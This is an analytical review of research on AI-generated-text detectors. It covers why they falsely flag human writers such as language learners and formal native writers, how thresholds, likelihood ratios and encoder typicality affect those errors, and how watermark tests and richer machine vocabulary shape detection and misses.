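The threshold explains most of the near-100% rates for token-statistics detectors. The log-likelihood detector flags texts with a perplexity below about 148, while the manuscripts' average score implies a perplexity in the twenties, which is normal for human writing. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 21.2 for its human texts, measured with GPT-2 XL. The log-rank threshold is even more extreme. If the logarithms are natural, a text avoids being flagged only if its typical token ranks about 245th or lower among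 the model's likely next tokens. In the manuscripts, the typical token ranked fourth or fifth.

A stricter threshold removes these false positives, but the detector then misses much of the machine text. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) set each detector's threshold to flag about 0.1% of a sample of human texts. On 7,521 other human texts, log-likelihood then flagged eight, log-rank five and Fast-DetectGPT 21. Log-likelihood caught 14.5% of the machine texts, log-rank 13% and Fast-DetectGPT 60%. The benchmark's creators had altered most of the machine texts to make them harder to detect.

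Fast-DetectGPT's rate of 25.2% in the editing study also depends on an arbitrary threshold. Bao and colleagues let the user set the threshold. Park and colleagues chose one equivalent to a score of 0, which is in the middle of the usual human range, and used the same threshold for LastDE+.

The rate of 0.0% for Binoculars may be misleading too. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) defines the score as a ratio that is lower for machine text, with a threshold of 0.901. Park and colleagues list a threshold of 1.0 and a formula in which a higher ratio makes a text look more machine-like. That would be correct if they had inverted the ratio first, but they don't say that they did. If they didn't, they interpreted the scores backwards, and the manuscripts' average ratio would be about 0.905, so close to the published threshold that Binoculars might have flagged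 a large share of them.

The high rates for RoBERTa and RADAR are harder to explain. Both detectors give a probability, so 0.5 is the natural threshold. At that threshold, the same RoBERTa detector has a false positive rate of 6.59% and RADAR has one of 3.48%, according to benchmark figures that Li and Wan reproduce. Genre could explain part of the difference, since another RoBERTa classifier flagged about three-quarters of the scientific abstracts in Creanga and Dinu's test. But academic work makes up only about half of the Wordvice archive. Even if RoBERTa had flagged all of it, it would also have had to flag about 85% of the rest, including the admission essays, to reach its overall rate of 93.1%.

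Alternatively, the researchers may have swapped the classifier's two outputs, the probability that a text is human and the probability that it is machine-made. A swap would turn a false positive rate of 6.9%, which is close to the benchmark figure, into 93.1%. Nothing in the study confirms this. If it happened, editing would have moved RoBERTa's and RADAR's scores in the opposite direction to the one reported. The same may be true of MAGE's scores, because the researchers loaded all three detectors in the same way. Editing would still have raised some detectors' scores and lowered others.

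Testing a few machine-written texts would have immediately revealed a mistake of this kind. The study tested none, so it can't show whether any of the 13 detectors, as configured, could separate human from machine writing.

### The same edits, opposite effects

After editing, MAGE's false positive rate fell by 9.1 percentage points, while LastDE+'s rose by 7.4 and Fast-DetectGPT's by 6.4. Professional editing before submission may therefore raise or lower a researcher's risk of a false accusation, depending on which detector the journal uses.

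Park and colleagues also report a second set of rates for the same years, without explaining why it differs. In that set, MAGE's rate falls from 21.9% to 8.9% and LastDE+'s rises from 19.5% to 26.4%. Every clear change goes in the same direction in both sets, except that DivEye's rate rises slightly in one and falls in the other.

The effect of editing on the score reached 0.2 in only seven of the 13 detectors. For documents from 2023 to 2025, it reached 0.2 in only two, Entropy and BiScope. Some authors may have polished those later documents with AI before submitting them, leaving less for the editor to change.

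The size of the effect on the score is a poor guide to how many writers editing puts at risk. Entropy, GLTR and log-rank are among the seven, but they flagged nearly every document both before and after editing. Fast-DetectGPT isn't among them, yet it flagged about one document in 16 only after editing, without subtracting any documents that editing cleared. The threshold affects how much the false positive rate changes, although Park and colleagues say it doesn't because both versions are judged against the same one. A label changes only if the score crosses the threshold, and few scores will cross a threshold set far from most of them.

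Heavier editing generally went with larger changes in detector scores. MAGE's average score fell by 0.032 in the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.214 in the most heavily edited fifth. Fast-DetectGPT's average score rose by 0.025 and 0.055 in the same two groups. For a few detectors, including BiScope and Entropy, the lightest edits moved the score in the opposite direction to heavier ones. The amount of editing explained at most about 4% of the variation in score changes for any detector. Editors also change more when the original English is weaker, so the scores of heavily edited documents may have changed differently because of the original writing.

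Judging by the log-likelihood scores, editing lowered perplexity by roughly a tenth. This fits the idea that correcting grammar makes a text more predictable, and it may explain why scores rose for all the token-statistics detectors. It doesn't explain why MAGE's scores fell. MAGE is a trained classifier and may have learned to associate features of weaker English with machine text.

All 13 detectors are public, so the results may not apply to the commercial products that universities buy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 306 polished, human-written abstracts published from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. After Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. But the companies could have trained their detectors on the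 original abstracts, which had been online for years, and Karr and colleagues didn't test versions edited by people.

### What the edits did to vocabulary

Editing barely changed how varied the vocabulary was. In a random sample of 6,000 pairs, the average type-token ratio rose from 0.407 to 0.412, which would mean about five more distinct words in a 1,000-word document. The ratios are comparable because editing hardly changed the documents' length. On average, words became about a twentieth of a letter longer, and sentences became slightly less than one word shorter.

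Editing hardly changed the vocabulary, so the study is a weak test of whether a limited vocabulary causes false positives. But MAGE's false positive rate fell by more than half, and five extra words per thousand are unlikely to be the reason. A detector's classifications can therefore change a great deal without much change in lexical diversity.

Documents whose type-token ratio rose more tended to get slightly lower machine scores in all three detector families, as the hypothesis predicts. But the correlations were only −0.06 to −0.07, so the change in type-token ratio accounts for about half of 1% of the variation in scores.

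The type-token ratio also doesn't reflect how common the words are. An editor who replaces "big" with "substantial" throughout a paper leaves the ratio unchanged but makes the wording rarer. Park and colleagues didn't measure word frequency, but they sorted a sample of the edits by type. About 14% changed only word choice, 16% changed only grammar, and two-thirds mixed several kinds of change. They report score changes by type of edit only for RoBERTa, whose machine score rose by 0.011 after word-choice edits and fell by 0.004 after grammar edits. If better word choice made text look more human, the score should have fallen after the word-choice edits. But the changes are tiny, and their direction is in doubt if the researchers did mix up RoBERTa's outputs.

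The MAGE results come closest to supporting the hypothesis. MAGE flagged 25.3% of the originals that needed heavy editing, compared with 19.2% of all originals. After editing, it flagged 9.4% and 8.5% respectively, which closed most of the gap. Taken at face value, this means editors removed something in the weaker English that had made MAGE more likely to flag it. That could have been limited or awkward word choice, grammar errors or clumsy sentences. Editors usually fix all of these at once, so the results can't separate them.

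### Strict writing conditions in Russian

The editing study keeps the author and content the same, but it doesn't examine the conditions in which the author wrote the original. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, argues that these conditions may explain part of the gap in machine scores between groups of writers. A strict brief limits wording, editorial rules standardize the structure, and a template fixes the layout. All three could make human writing look more machine-like. A group that usually writes under such conditions would then get higher machine scores, regardless of its members' vocabulary.

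This could apply to the Stanford test, where the TOEFL candidates answered set questions and the college applicants chose their own stories. If Kirichenko is right, the detectors might also have flagged a native speaker who had trained for the same exam.

To test the effect of conditions, Kirichenko had four AI models write Russian texts on 45 tasks. Each model worked from three versions of every task: a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief, and a brief that told it to avoid typical features of machine text. He then compared texts by the same model on the same task, so that only the wording of the brief differed. He scored the texts in four ways:

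- A style index combined countable features of the text into a score from 0 to 100.
- A trained classifier used 22 such features to estimate the probability that a text was machine-made.
- A Russian language model measured the average surprise per token.
- Another AI model judged each text against a set of written criteria.

The table shows how each score changed from the neutral brief.

| Scoring method | Brief to avoid machine features | Strict editorial brief |
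|---|---|---|
| Style index | 1.77 points less machine-like | 3.28 points more machine-like |
| Trained classifier | 0.094 less machine-like | 0.052 more machine-like |
| Average surprise | 0.114 higher, so less machine-like | No clear change |
| AI judge | 0.52 points more machine-like | No clear change after correction for multiple tests |

The brief to avoid machine features made the texts look more human to three of the methods and more machine-like to the AI judge. Kirichenko concludes that the four methods don't measure a single property called machine-likeness. The judge's scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, because 86% of all documents received one of two scores, and scores for the same text typically varied by almost five points between runs, about nine times the reported change.

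The disagreement between features of the same text is more convincing. Under this brief, the texts became 1.77 points less machine-like on Kirichenko's style index, but 2.03 points more machine-like when he removed formatting features such as headings and lists from the index. The classifier's change almost disappeared without those features. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from layout rather than wording. In one case, removing the bold markers without changing any words turned a confident machine verdict into a human one.

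The strict brief is closer to Kirichenko's argument about human writers, and it clearly raised two of the four scores. The classifier's score was still higher after he removed the formatting features, but the style index's was not. Kirichenko developed the style index himself, though he reports results that count against it. The classifier's result covers only 15 tasks, all search-engine marketing texts.

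These comparisons involve only machine-written texts, so they can't show that strict conditions affect people's writing in the same way. Kirichenko's 803 human texts offer some indirect evidence. He ranked their sources by how strictly they regulate writing. The classifier's typical false positive rate was 6.6% for scientific prose, the most regulated kind, 2.6% for template-based marketing texts, 1.3% for news, and 6.4% for free-form prose, the least regulated. If strict conditions were the main cause of false positives, free-form prose should have had the lowest rate. But the free-form rate comes from only two test splits, and each level of regulation matches a single genre, so the effects of regulation and genre can't be separated. A direct test would ask the same people to write about the same subject under both a strict and a loose brief.

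## Detectors that flag formal, fluent writers

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that fluent, formal writers are most at risk from detectors, more so than learners of English. He trained a detector in a standard way on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers from early 2023. The detector used ELECTRA, an encoder, which is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 33.5% of a set of human-written New York Times articles.

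The top-scoring tenth of the articles all scored at least 0.992, while the average scores for text from seven families of language model ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Smirnov concludes that the detector ranks formal human writers above machines, though this holds only for the highest-scoring articles. Two-thirds of the articles scored below 0.5, so the typical article still looked more human than typical machine text. But the detector flagged the other third, and a limited vocabulary can't explain why, because New York Times reporters don't have small vocabularies. Al Ali and colleagues had seen something similar in Czech, where their own detectors flagged advanced writers more often than weaker ones.

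### Half of a likelihood ratio

Knowing how likely a machine is to produce a text isn't enough to judge who wrote it. The answer also depends on how likely a person is to produce the same text. The sound measure of the evidence is the ratio of the two, or the difference of their logarithms:

$$\text{LR}(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{machine})}{p(x \mid \text{human})} \qquad \log \text{LR}(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{machine}) - \log p(x \mid \text{human})$$

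A ratio above 1 is evidence that a machine wrote the text, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that a person did. A raw log-likelihood detector measures only how likely a machine is to write the text, and it estimates this with a reference model rather than the suspected machine. It doesn't account for how likely a person is to write the same text, so it gives a machine-like score to any text that people and machines are both likely to write.

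This example uses invented probabilities for a plain text and a rare one.

| Text | Probability given machine | Probability given human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.5 |
| Rare | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 10 |

People are twice as likely as the machine to write the plain text, so if half of all texts are machine-made, the chance that a machine wrote it is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. The machine is ten times as likely as people to write the rare text, so the chance there is 10/11, or 91%. A raw detector with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 uses only the machine's probability of writing each text, so it flags the plain text, which is probably human, and passes the rare one, which is probably machine-made.

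Smirnov tested this argument by gradually restoring the missing term. Nobody knows the true probability that a person would write a given text, so he substituted a baseline calculated from the reference model, like the one Fast-DetectGPT subtracts. He then compared formal essays, which he classes as native writing, with informal human writing. Without the baseline, a formal essay scored as more machine-like than an informal text 78% of the time. With the full baseline, that fell to 51%, close to chance.

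In another version of the test, the baseline came from a copy of GPT-2 trained further on human writing. Including this baseline raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.992 for telling machine text from New York Times articles, and from 0.805 to 0.907 for telling it from formal essays.

Normalised detectors should therefore treat formal writers better than raw detectors do. Park and colleagues' results on human manuscripts seem to support this, though much of the difference comes from the thresholds used. They found false positive rates of almost 100% for log-rank and GLTR, 25.2% for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.0% for Binoculars. But at the strictest threshold in the figures that Li and Wan reproduce, GLTR flagged fewer human texts than Fast-DetectGPT did. Smirnov's comparison of 78% with 51% is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

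Fast-DetectGPT only partly avoids this problem, because its baseline reflects what a language model predicts at each point, which is a rough substitute for what people write there. Smirnov also reports that restoring the baseline made detectors worse at identifying text from unfamiliar models.

### Typicality inside the encoder

A trained classifier doesn't calculate a likelihood, so the missing term can't directly explain its mistakes. Smirnov argues that they arise because the encoder underneath the classifier already arranges texts by typicality, or how predictable they are to the model, and training mostly amplifies this arrangement.

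He started with encoders that nobody had trained to detect machine text. An encoder's numbers place each text at a point in space. He found the average point for a set of machine texts and the average point for the informal human answers in HC3, and drew a line from the human average to the machine average. A text's score is its position along that line:

$$s(x) = \mathbf{h}(x)\cdot\mathbf{d}$$

Here **h**(x) is the text's list of coordinates and **d** is the direction of the line.

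The table shows how often a text from each group lay nearer the machine end than an informal human answer did. People wrote all these texts, so a line that tracked machine authorship should give figures near 0.5. The essays by learners of English are exam scripts from the FCE collection.

| Encoder | New York Times, before detector training | New York Times, after detector training | Learners' essays, before detector training |
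|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.806 | 0.889 | 0.090 |
| RoBERTa | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.204 |
| DeBERTa | 0.834 | 0.967 | 0.064 |

Most of the tendency to confuse formal journalism with machine text existed before any detector training, and training slightly reduced it in RoBERTa. The learners' essays lay at the opposite end of the line from the journalism and looked even more human than the informal answers. They were also less predictable to GPT-2 than those answers, by about one standard deviation. In a separate collection of human and machine texts, the machine text fell nearer the human end of this line about two times in three, so the line doesn't measure machine authorship.

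It is less certain that the line represents typicality. Smirnov says he found it without supervision, but he did need texts labeled human and machine. HC3's human answers are informal, so a line from their average to the machine average could capture formality even if typicality played no part. Kirichenko warns of this kind of confusion in test collections generally. In his Russian corpus, a text's source alone was enough to separate human from machine almost perfectly.

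Smirnov's own checks gave mixed evidence on whether the detectors respond to typicality or to formality. Across 16 language models, the direction for typicality and a direction for formality had an average cosine of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they were identical. A simple detector that counted sequences of characters, without using a language model, flagged 90% of the New York Times articles at its own threshold. But when he changed the mix of texts so that the two groups of writers swapped places in typicality, the detectors flagged the informal writers more often with all ten encoders he tried, which formality alone wouldn't predict.

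If an encoder already separates human from machine text, a detector should need very little training. Smirnov froze four encoders, so that training couldn't change them, and fitted a simple classifier to 12 human and 12 machine texts. Its average AUROC over six test collections was 0.900, compared with 0.895 for detectors trained in full. But he also reports a range of 0.73 to 0.80 for classifiers trained on 24 examples and tested on unfamiliar text, and results varied widely between runs, so the two methods are less certain to perform equally well than the averages suggest.

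The small classifier was also much worse at telling machine text from formal essays, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.97 after full training. Full training evidently teaches a detector something about formal human writing, which is hard to reconcile with the words "not learning" in the paper's title.

### Changing the text but not its author

A better test of the mechanism is to change how typical a text is while keeping its origin the same. For machine text, this can be done by changing the temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. One of Smirnov's RoBERTa detectors caught nearly all of GPT-2 Large's text at a temperature of 0.5. A correction he made to the detector raised its detection rate by 17 percentage points at 0.7 and 12 at 1.0, so the uncorrected version must have missed at least that much of the text. This fits the typicality explanation, although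 higher-temperature text may also really be closer to human writing.

Correcting the grammar in learners' essays raised their machine scores by 0.15 to 0.21, even though the learners had supplied the content and most of the words. Their errors had kept the scores lower, as Al Ali and colleagues suspected from the Czech essays. A learner who masters grammar before building a large vocabulary could therefore face a growing risk of false accusation for a while.

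The effect may not occur with every detector, since professional editing lowered some scores in Park and colleagues' study. If a language model makes the corrections, its own style may also contribute to any increase in scores.

### What a threshold can and can't fix

Changing one detector's threshold cut the share of formal essays it flagged from 40% to 5.5%. The effect was even larger for text that mixes Hindi and English. Smirnov's ELECTRA detector flagged 46.5% of this text at the default threshold and none at a threshold that still caught 90% of the machine texts.

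At that stricter setting, the detector flagged 8% of formal essays, 7.1% of research papers, 0.8% of New York Times articles and about 0.1% of learners' essays. These rates were much lower than at the default setting, but the detector was still about 80 times as likely to falsely flag a formal essay as a learner's.

The figure for the New York Times is hard to reconcile with another of Smirnov's results. He reports that an ELECTRA detector of the same kind caught none of the machine texts at a threshold that flagged 1% of the articles. Unless the machine texts differed, a detector that catches 90% of them while flagging 0.8% of the articles can't catch none while flagging 1%. He warns, though, against comparing these rates with those from other training methods.

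Developers can also choose a detector's threshold using writers unlike the people it will be used on. Smirnov set the thresholds of eight detectors so that each flagged 5% of informal human writing. At those thresholds, the four strongest detectors flagged between 71% and 98% of the formal essays, and the other four flagged between 2% and 12%.

Smirnov also proves that no threshold can make a detector treat the two groups equally if the detector scores human texts only by how typical they are. Choosing what share of machine text to catch fixes the threshold, and therefore the share of each group that the detector flags. Stretching or squeezing the scale of scores makes no difference, because the texts stay in the same order. The proof assumes the detector uses a single direction. He finds this nearly true for familiar kinds of text, but on unfamiliar text the detectors used three to ten directions.

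### Attempts to remove the bias

Smirnov compared 56 detectors and found that those better at catching text from unfamiliar models tended to flag formal human writing more often. His plot leaves out 20 detectors that were weak on both measures. Any remaining detector that is weak on one measure must therefore be stronger on the other, so the omission could create an apparent trade-off even if the two measures are unrelated. By contrast, Stowe and colleagues found a weak tendency among 16 detectors for the more accurate ones to be less biased.

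Attempts to repair individual detectors provide stronger evidence. One method penalizes a detector during training when its scores correlate with how predictable the text is. In Smirnov's tests, this reduced the correlation across all texts to about 0.03, but it was still 0.12 among New York Times articles, 0.36 among informal answers and 0.74 among machine texts. The three groups' average scores had shifted in a way that offset these correlations when the groups were combined.

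The penalty left formal writers worse off. With the threshold adjusted to catch the same share of machine text, the false positive rate for formal essays rose from 40% to 98% in a RoBERTa detector and from 19% to 62% in a DeBERTa one. The detectors also could no longer recognize text from unfamiliar models. Applying the penalty separately within each group avoided the cancellation but still didn't protect formal writers.

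Combining detectors didn't help in Smirnov's test either. Eight detectors joined with learned weights flagged 19.8% of formal human texts, compared with 7.6% for the best single detector, because they all shared the same bias. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) reports that combining detectors reduced false positives on academic prose, but it doesn't break down its results by the writers' background, so the improvement could have mostly benefited some groups.

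Training on formal human writing worked better. Smirnov set the detector to catch 90% of machine text from unfamiliar sources. Adding labeled formal essays to the training data cut the false positive rate for such essays from 68% to 42%, but the benefit didn't carry over to other groups. When he added only learners' essays, the rate for formal essays rose to 72%. When he added both, the rate was 50% for formal essays and 17% for learners' essays.

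*MELD* (2026) describes a detector that uses the same remedy on a large scale. Its training data include 1.25 million machine rewrites of human research passages from before 2021. Each rewrite matches its original in topic, field, length and mathematical content, so a detector can't tell them apart by topic or academic setting. Smirnov's results suggest that this should help researchers, but that essayists and learners may need matched examples of their own.

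Smirnov's own remedy subtracts part of each text's typicality score from its coordinates, without changing the training. In the ELECTRA detector, this reduced the false positive rate for New York Times articles from 33.5% to 19.5%, and the detector still caught 99.4% of ChatGPT's answers. It also helped with DeBERTa, but in RoBERTa it raised the false positive rate by about eight percentage points. Smirnov identifies formal essays by native speakers as the case that this kind of correction can't fix.

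### Learners and formal native writers

According to Smirnov, developers can protect learners from false positives, but not native speakers who write formally. Detectors that he trained with fairness in mind, using RoBERTa and DeBERTa, flagged at most 13% of the learners' FCE essays while catching 90% of machine text from unfamiliar sources, even though their training data included no learners' essays. With every encoder, the detectors still flagged many of the formal essays.

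The protection is only relative, since 13% is about one learner in eight, and with ELECTRA the rate was 46%. Smirnov also tested only one collection of learners' writing, the FCE essays, which were less predictable than the human texts he compared them with. The TOEFL essays in the Stanford test were more predictable than the human texts they were compared with, and detectors flagged 61% of them. Most of the detectors that Stowe and colleagues tested were also more likely to flag learners.

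These results may be compatible, since a learner who makes few errors may write English as predictable as a formal native writer's. If so, weak English and formal English could both explain why detectors mistake human writing for machine text.

*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites Dalalah and Dalalah (2023), who found that detectors were especially likely to wrongly flag literature reviews, which tend to be formal and formulaic. But formal prose doesn't mislead every detector. The two commercial products that Karr and colleagues tested flagged none of the polished human abstracts.

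Avoiding a flag by writing differently would be hard. Smirnov calculates that a formal essayist would have to write less typically than up to 76% of people, while a journalist would have to write less typically than 10% to 29%. When he made some texts as atypical as he could without changing their meaning, the strongest detectors still flagged many of them.

Smirnov concedes that his argument applies to groups of writers, not individual texts. Only a fifth of the articles in the tenth that ELECTRA rated most typical were also in RoBERTa's top tenth. ELECTRA's ratings correlated with a high share of function words such as "the" and "of", and RoBERTa's with sentence length. The size of the effects depends on HC3, whose machine text is from early 2023. On text from commercial models of 2025, the untrained direction placed New York Times articles nearer the machine end than the machine text,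 and the fully trained detectors did better in every comparison.

The problem may also be easier to fix in detectors built on larger models. One built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters flagged 61% of the articles at its default threshold. With a new threshold, it flagged 16% and still caught 90% of machine text. Smirnov found the same bias towards formal prose in Chinese, but his test in French was inconclusive.

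### Watermarks and repeated phrases

Watermarking lets a detector identify machine text without guessing from style. The company that runs a language model uses a secret key to influence the model's choice of tokens, and a test then checks for traces of the key. In *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) argue that this test avoids the bias against learners because its false positive rate is the same for any human text. Human writers don't know the key, so their wording, whether plain or formal, should match it no more often than chance.

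In one common scheme, the key and the preceding few tokens determine a "green list" that contains, for example, a quarter of the vocabulary. The model leans towards green tokens, and the test counts them. If a text has T tokens, S of them green, and a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, the score is

$$z = \frac{S - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

A person who writes 200 tokens will use about 50 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A test that flags scores above 4 would flag the text only if it had at least 75 green tokens. The usual bell-curve approximation gives a probability of about 3 in 100,000 for this, but the exact probability is about twice as high.

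Researchers had previously checked these false positive rates on only about 500 unwatermarked texts. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) tested them on 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten keys, which gave a million results for each setting. The rates were much higher than the theory predicted, partly because the theory assumed a bell curve and partly because of repetition in the texts.

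The same few tokens always produce the same green list, so a repeated phrase gives the same result every time. Suppose a phrase appears 35 times and its last token is green, which had a one-in-four chance. A test that treats the 35 appearances as independent calculates the probability as (1/4)³⁵, or about 1 in 10²¹. Fernandez and colleagues found an ordinary text with a probability that low because it kept repeating the same formatting characters.

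They solved this by using exact probabilities and counting each combination of a token and its preceding tokens only once. The measured rates then matched the theory almost perfectly. *ByteMark* (2026) reports that, for a different watermark, counting every repeat raised the share of human texts flagged to 5.1% in Chinese and 4.0% in German, at a threshold that should flag 2.28%.

A poorly designed watermark test could penalize a writer who relies on stock phrases, even one with a large vocabulary. *Optimal Detection for Language Watermarks with Pseudorandom Collision* (2025) gives examples of repeated phrases from classic works of literature.

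In a well-designed watermark test, predictable wording causes misses instead of false positives. When a model is nearly certain of the next token, the watermarking key can barely influence its choice. *TextSeal* (2026) gives a formula for a related scheme. Unmarked text of T tokens has an average score of T and a standard deviation of √T, and watermarking raises the average by at least 0.645 times the model's total uncertainty, measured with natural logarithms. For 200 tokens with an average uncertainty of 1, the guaranteed rise is 129 points, or about nine standard deviations. If the average uncertainty is 0.1, the guaranteed rise is less than one standard deviation.

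A watermark also can't show whose ideas a text expresses. Anthropic's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content* states that Claude models launched since August 2, 2026 support watermarks. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), the mark may appear even if Claude only proofread or translated a person's writing. Language learners have more reason than most people to ask for such help. In a statement quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*, OpenAI warned that watermarks could stigmatize AI as a writing aid for non-native speakers.

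The test also works only on text from companies that add a watermark, and someone has to make the test available. OpenAI is currently focusing its marking efforts on images and audio, Axios reports. *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, who designed one of the main text watermarks and used to work at OpenAI, said he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detection tools. Without such tools, a teacher who suspects that an essay is machine-written has to rely on a detector that judges its style.

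## Machine text that passes as human, the opposite error

Watermark tests tend to miss machine text when its wording is predictable. The vocabulary hypothesis implies the reverse for detectors that judge style, which should easily catch predictable machine text but mistake machine text with varied wording for human writing. How often they make this mistake depends partly on how varied machine wording is, and the evidence on that has changed since 2023.

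### Whether machine text has a poor vocabulary

*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveys 44 studies that compared machine and human writing. Almost all of those that measured lexical diversity found machine text less diverse, and only two found it more diverse. But 25 of the studies used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Only nine used more than one wording of their prompts, so most can't distinguish a model's usual vocabulary from its response to one particular prompt.

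Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) also found in *M4* that people used more distinct words than any of six early models. Together, the six models used about as many distinct words as people did, though their combined text was also a much larger sample, with more chances for new words to appear.

Type-token ratios look different for newer models. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) matched human passages with passages of similar length by GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows the average ratios.

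| Genre | Human | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.786 | 0.850–0.893 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.768 | 0.818–0.857 |
| Blog posts | 0.714 | 0.782–0.815 |
| News | 0.619 | 0.648–0.701 |
| Résumés | 0.533 | 0.542–0.609 |
| Novels | 0.513 | 0.519–0.563 |

The machine text had a more varied vocabulary than the human text in all 24 comparisons. In an Amazon review of about 80 words, a person used roughly 63 different words and Claude Opus 4 used roughly 71. The average gap was widest for Amazon reviews and blog posts and narrowest for novels. These models date from the first half of 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

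The choice of human writers can reverse the result. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) compared three benchmark collections. In PAN CLEF, where many of the human texts are old fiction, the machine texts had the higher ratio (0.590 vs. 0.555). In COLING, which draws on Wikipedia, Reddit and research papers, the human texts had the higher ratio (0.626 vs. 0.608). In Ghostbuster, a collection of essays, stories and news, both averaged 0.494.

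The machine texts were shorter in all three collections, which raises their ratio. At equal length, the machine texts might no longer have the higher ratio in PAN CLEF, and the human texts would probably have the higher ratio in Ghostbuster. The machine texts also compressed better under gzip in all three collections, which suggests more repetition. Creanga and Dinu found the opposite in their sample from M4.

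The same model can use a more or less varied vocabulary than human writers, depending on its settings. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) took 2,000 human texts and had Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, write 37 counterparts to each, every one with a different setting for how the model picks its next token. The human texts had an average MTLD, a measure of vocabulary variety, of 94.6. The averages for the 37 settings ranged from 24 to more than 15,000, and the setting with the highest average produced nonsense. Whoever runs a model can therefore change how varied its vocabulary is, and a comparison made under one setting may not hold under another.

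### What a richer machine vocabulary does to each error

Suppose a detector flags any text whose diversity score is below 70. Human scores average 95 and machine scores 45, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 20. The detector catches 89% of machine texts and flags 11% of human ones.

Suppose a new model is then released whose texts average 75. The false positive rate stays at 11%, because the human texts haven't changed, but the detector now misses 60% of the machine texts. To catch 89% of them again, the developer has to raise the threshold to 100, which flags 60% of the human texts. A richer machine vocabulary therefore causes more misses at first, and it causes more false positives only if the developer raises the threshold to compensate.

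The other option is to retrain the classifier on the passages in Jabarian and Imas's table, from which it could learn to treat varied wording as a sign of machine authorship. That would shift the risk of being mistaken for a machine from people with a limited vocabulary to people with a large one.

### The same change of wording, two opposite errors

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues tested how richer wording affected the detection of machine text as well as learners' essays. Detectors initially flagged up to 100% of 31 college admission essays written by ChatGPT. After ChatGPT reworded them in richer language, the essays' perplexity rose and the detectors flagged at most 13%. Rewording also lowered the highest detection rate for machine-written scientific abstracts from 68% to 28%.

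Richer wording had also removed most of the false positives on the learners' essays, which the detectors had flagged because the text was predictable. In both experiments, richer wording made the text less predictable, so the detectors were more likely to classify it as human, even when a machine had written it.

Some detectors of that period made few false positives, which protected plain writers, but they missed a lot of machine text. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) reports that GPTZero correctly classified 98.1% of human abstracts but only 24.3% of ChatGPT's. Its detection rate fell from 42.5% to 8.1% across three tasks that gave ChatGPT progressively more material to work from.

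Dubois and colleagues found that Binoculars had an AUROC above 0.99 on some of the least varied machine texts. On some of the most varied ones, the AUROC was below 0.02, so Binoculars almost always rated the machine text as more human than the human text. Much of that highly varied text was nonsense that any reader would notice, so the moderate settings are better evidence. In three of the settings closest to human diversity, the AUROC was 0.77, 0.87 and 0.92. Smirnov's earlier temperature experiment had a similar result.

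A setting's perplexity predicted these failures only moderately well, with a correlation of −0.46 with Binoculars' AUROC. The reference model's average uncertainty about the next token was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.91. When that uncertainty is high, the two models that Binoculars compares tend to disagree more, which pushes the score towards a human label.

A trained classifier was easier to fix. A RoBERTa detector trained on a mixture of all the settings was at least 95% accurate on each of them. But when Dubois and colleagues replaced the human news articles in the test with articles from another source, its average accuracy fell to 72%. Training on varied machine text had taught the detector to catch most of what it had missed, but it was poor at recognizing unfamiliar human writing.

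One proposal for Binoculars is to add a second threshold that would also flag text with an unusually high score. This would catch the strangest machine text, but it could also flag human writing with odd wording or many mistakes, which is relatively safe under the usual threshold.

Pudasaini and colleagues also link missed machine texts to vocabulary, but on weaker evidence. One of their classifiers missed 139 machine texts. Gzip shrank these to an average of 0.724 of their original size, against 0.535 for the texts it caught. They attribute the difference to high lexical diversity or varied structure in the missed texts. Length probably explains much of it, because the most common length among the missed texts was 14 words, and gzip hardly compresses files that short. The medians are much closer, at 0.557 and 0.510.

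### Why a lower false positive rate means more misses

Even a perfect detector would face a trade-off between the two errors. Whatever its method, a detector divides all possible texts into a set F that it flags and a remainder that it passes. Its detection rate is the probability that a machine text falls in F, and its false positive rate is the probability that a human text does. If P_M and P_H are the machine and human probabilities, the difference between the two rates is

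$$P_M(F) - P_H(F) = \sum_{x \in F} \left[P_M(x) - P_H(x)\right] \le \text{TV}$$

The sum is largest when F contains exactly those texts that a machine is more likely to write than a person is. It then equals TV, the total variation behind Schnell's limit on average error. Rearranging gives

$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false positive rate} + \text{TV}$$

If the total variation is 0.5 and a university accepts a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 51% of machine text. The best possible detector may catch less, because the set F that gives the full difference of 0.5 may have a false positive rate well above 1%.

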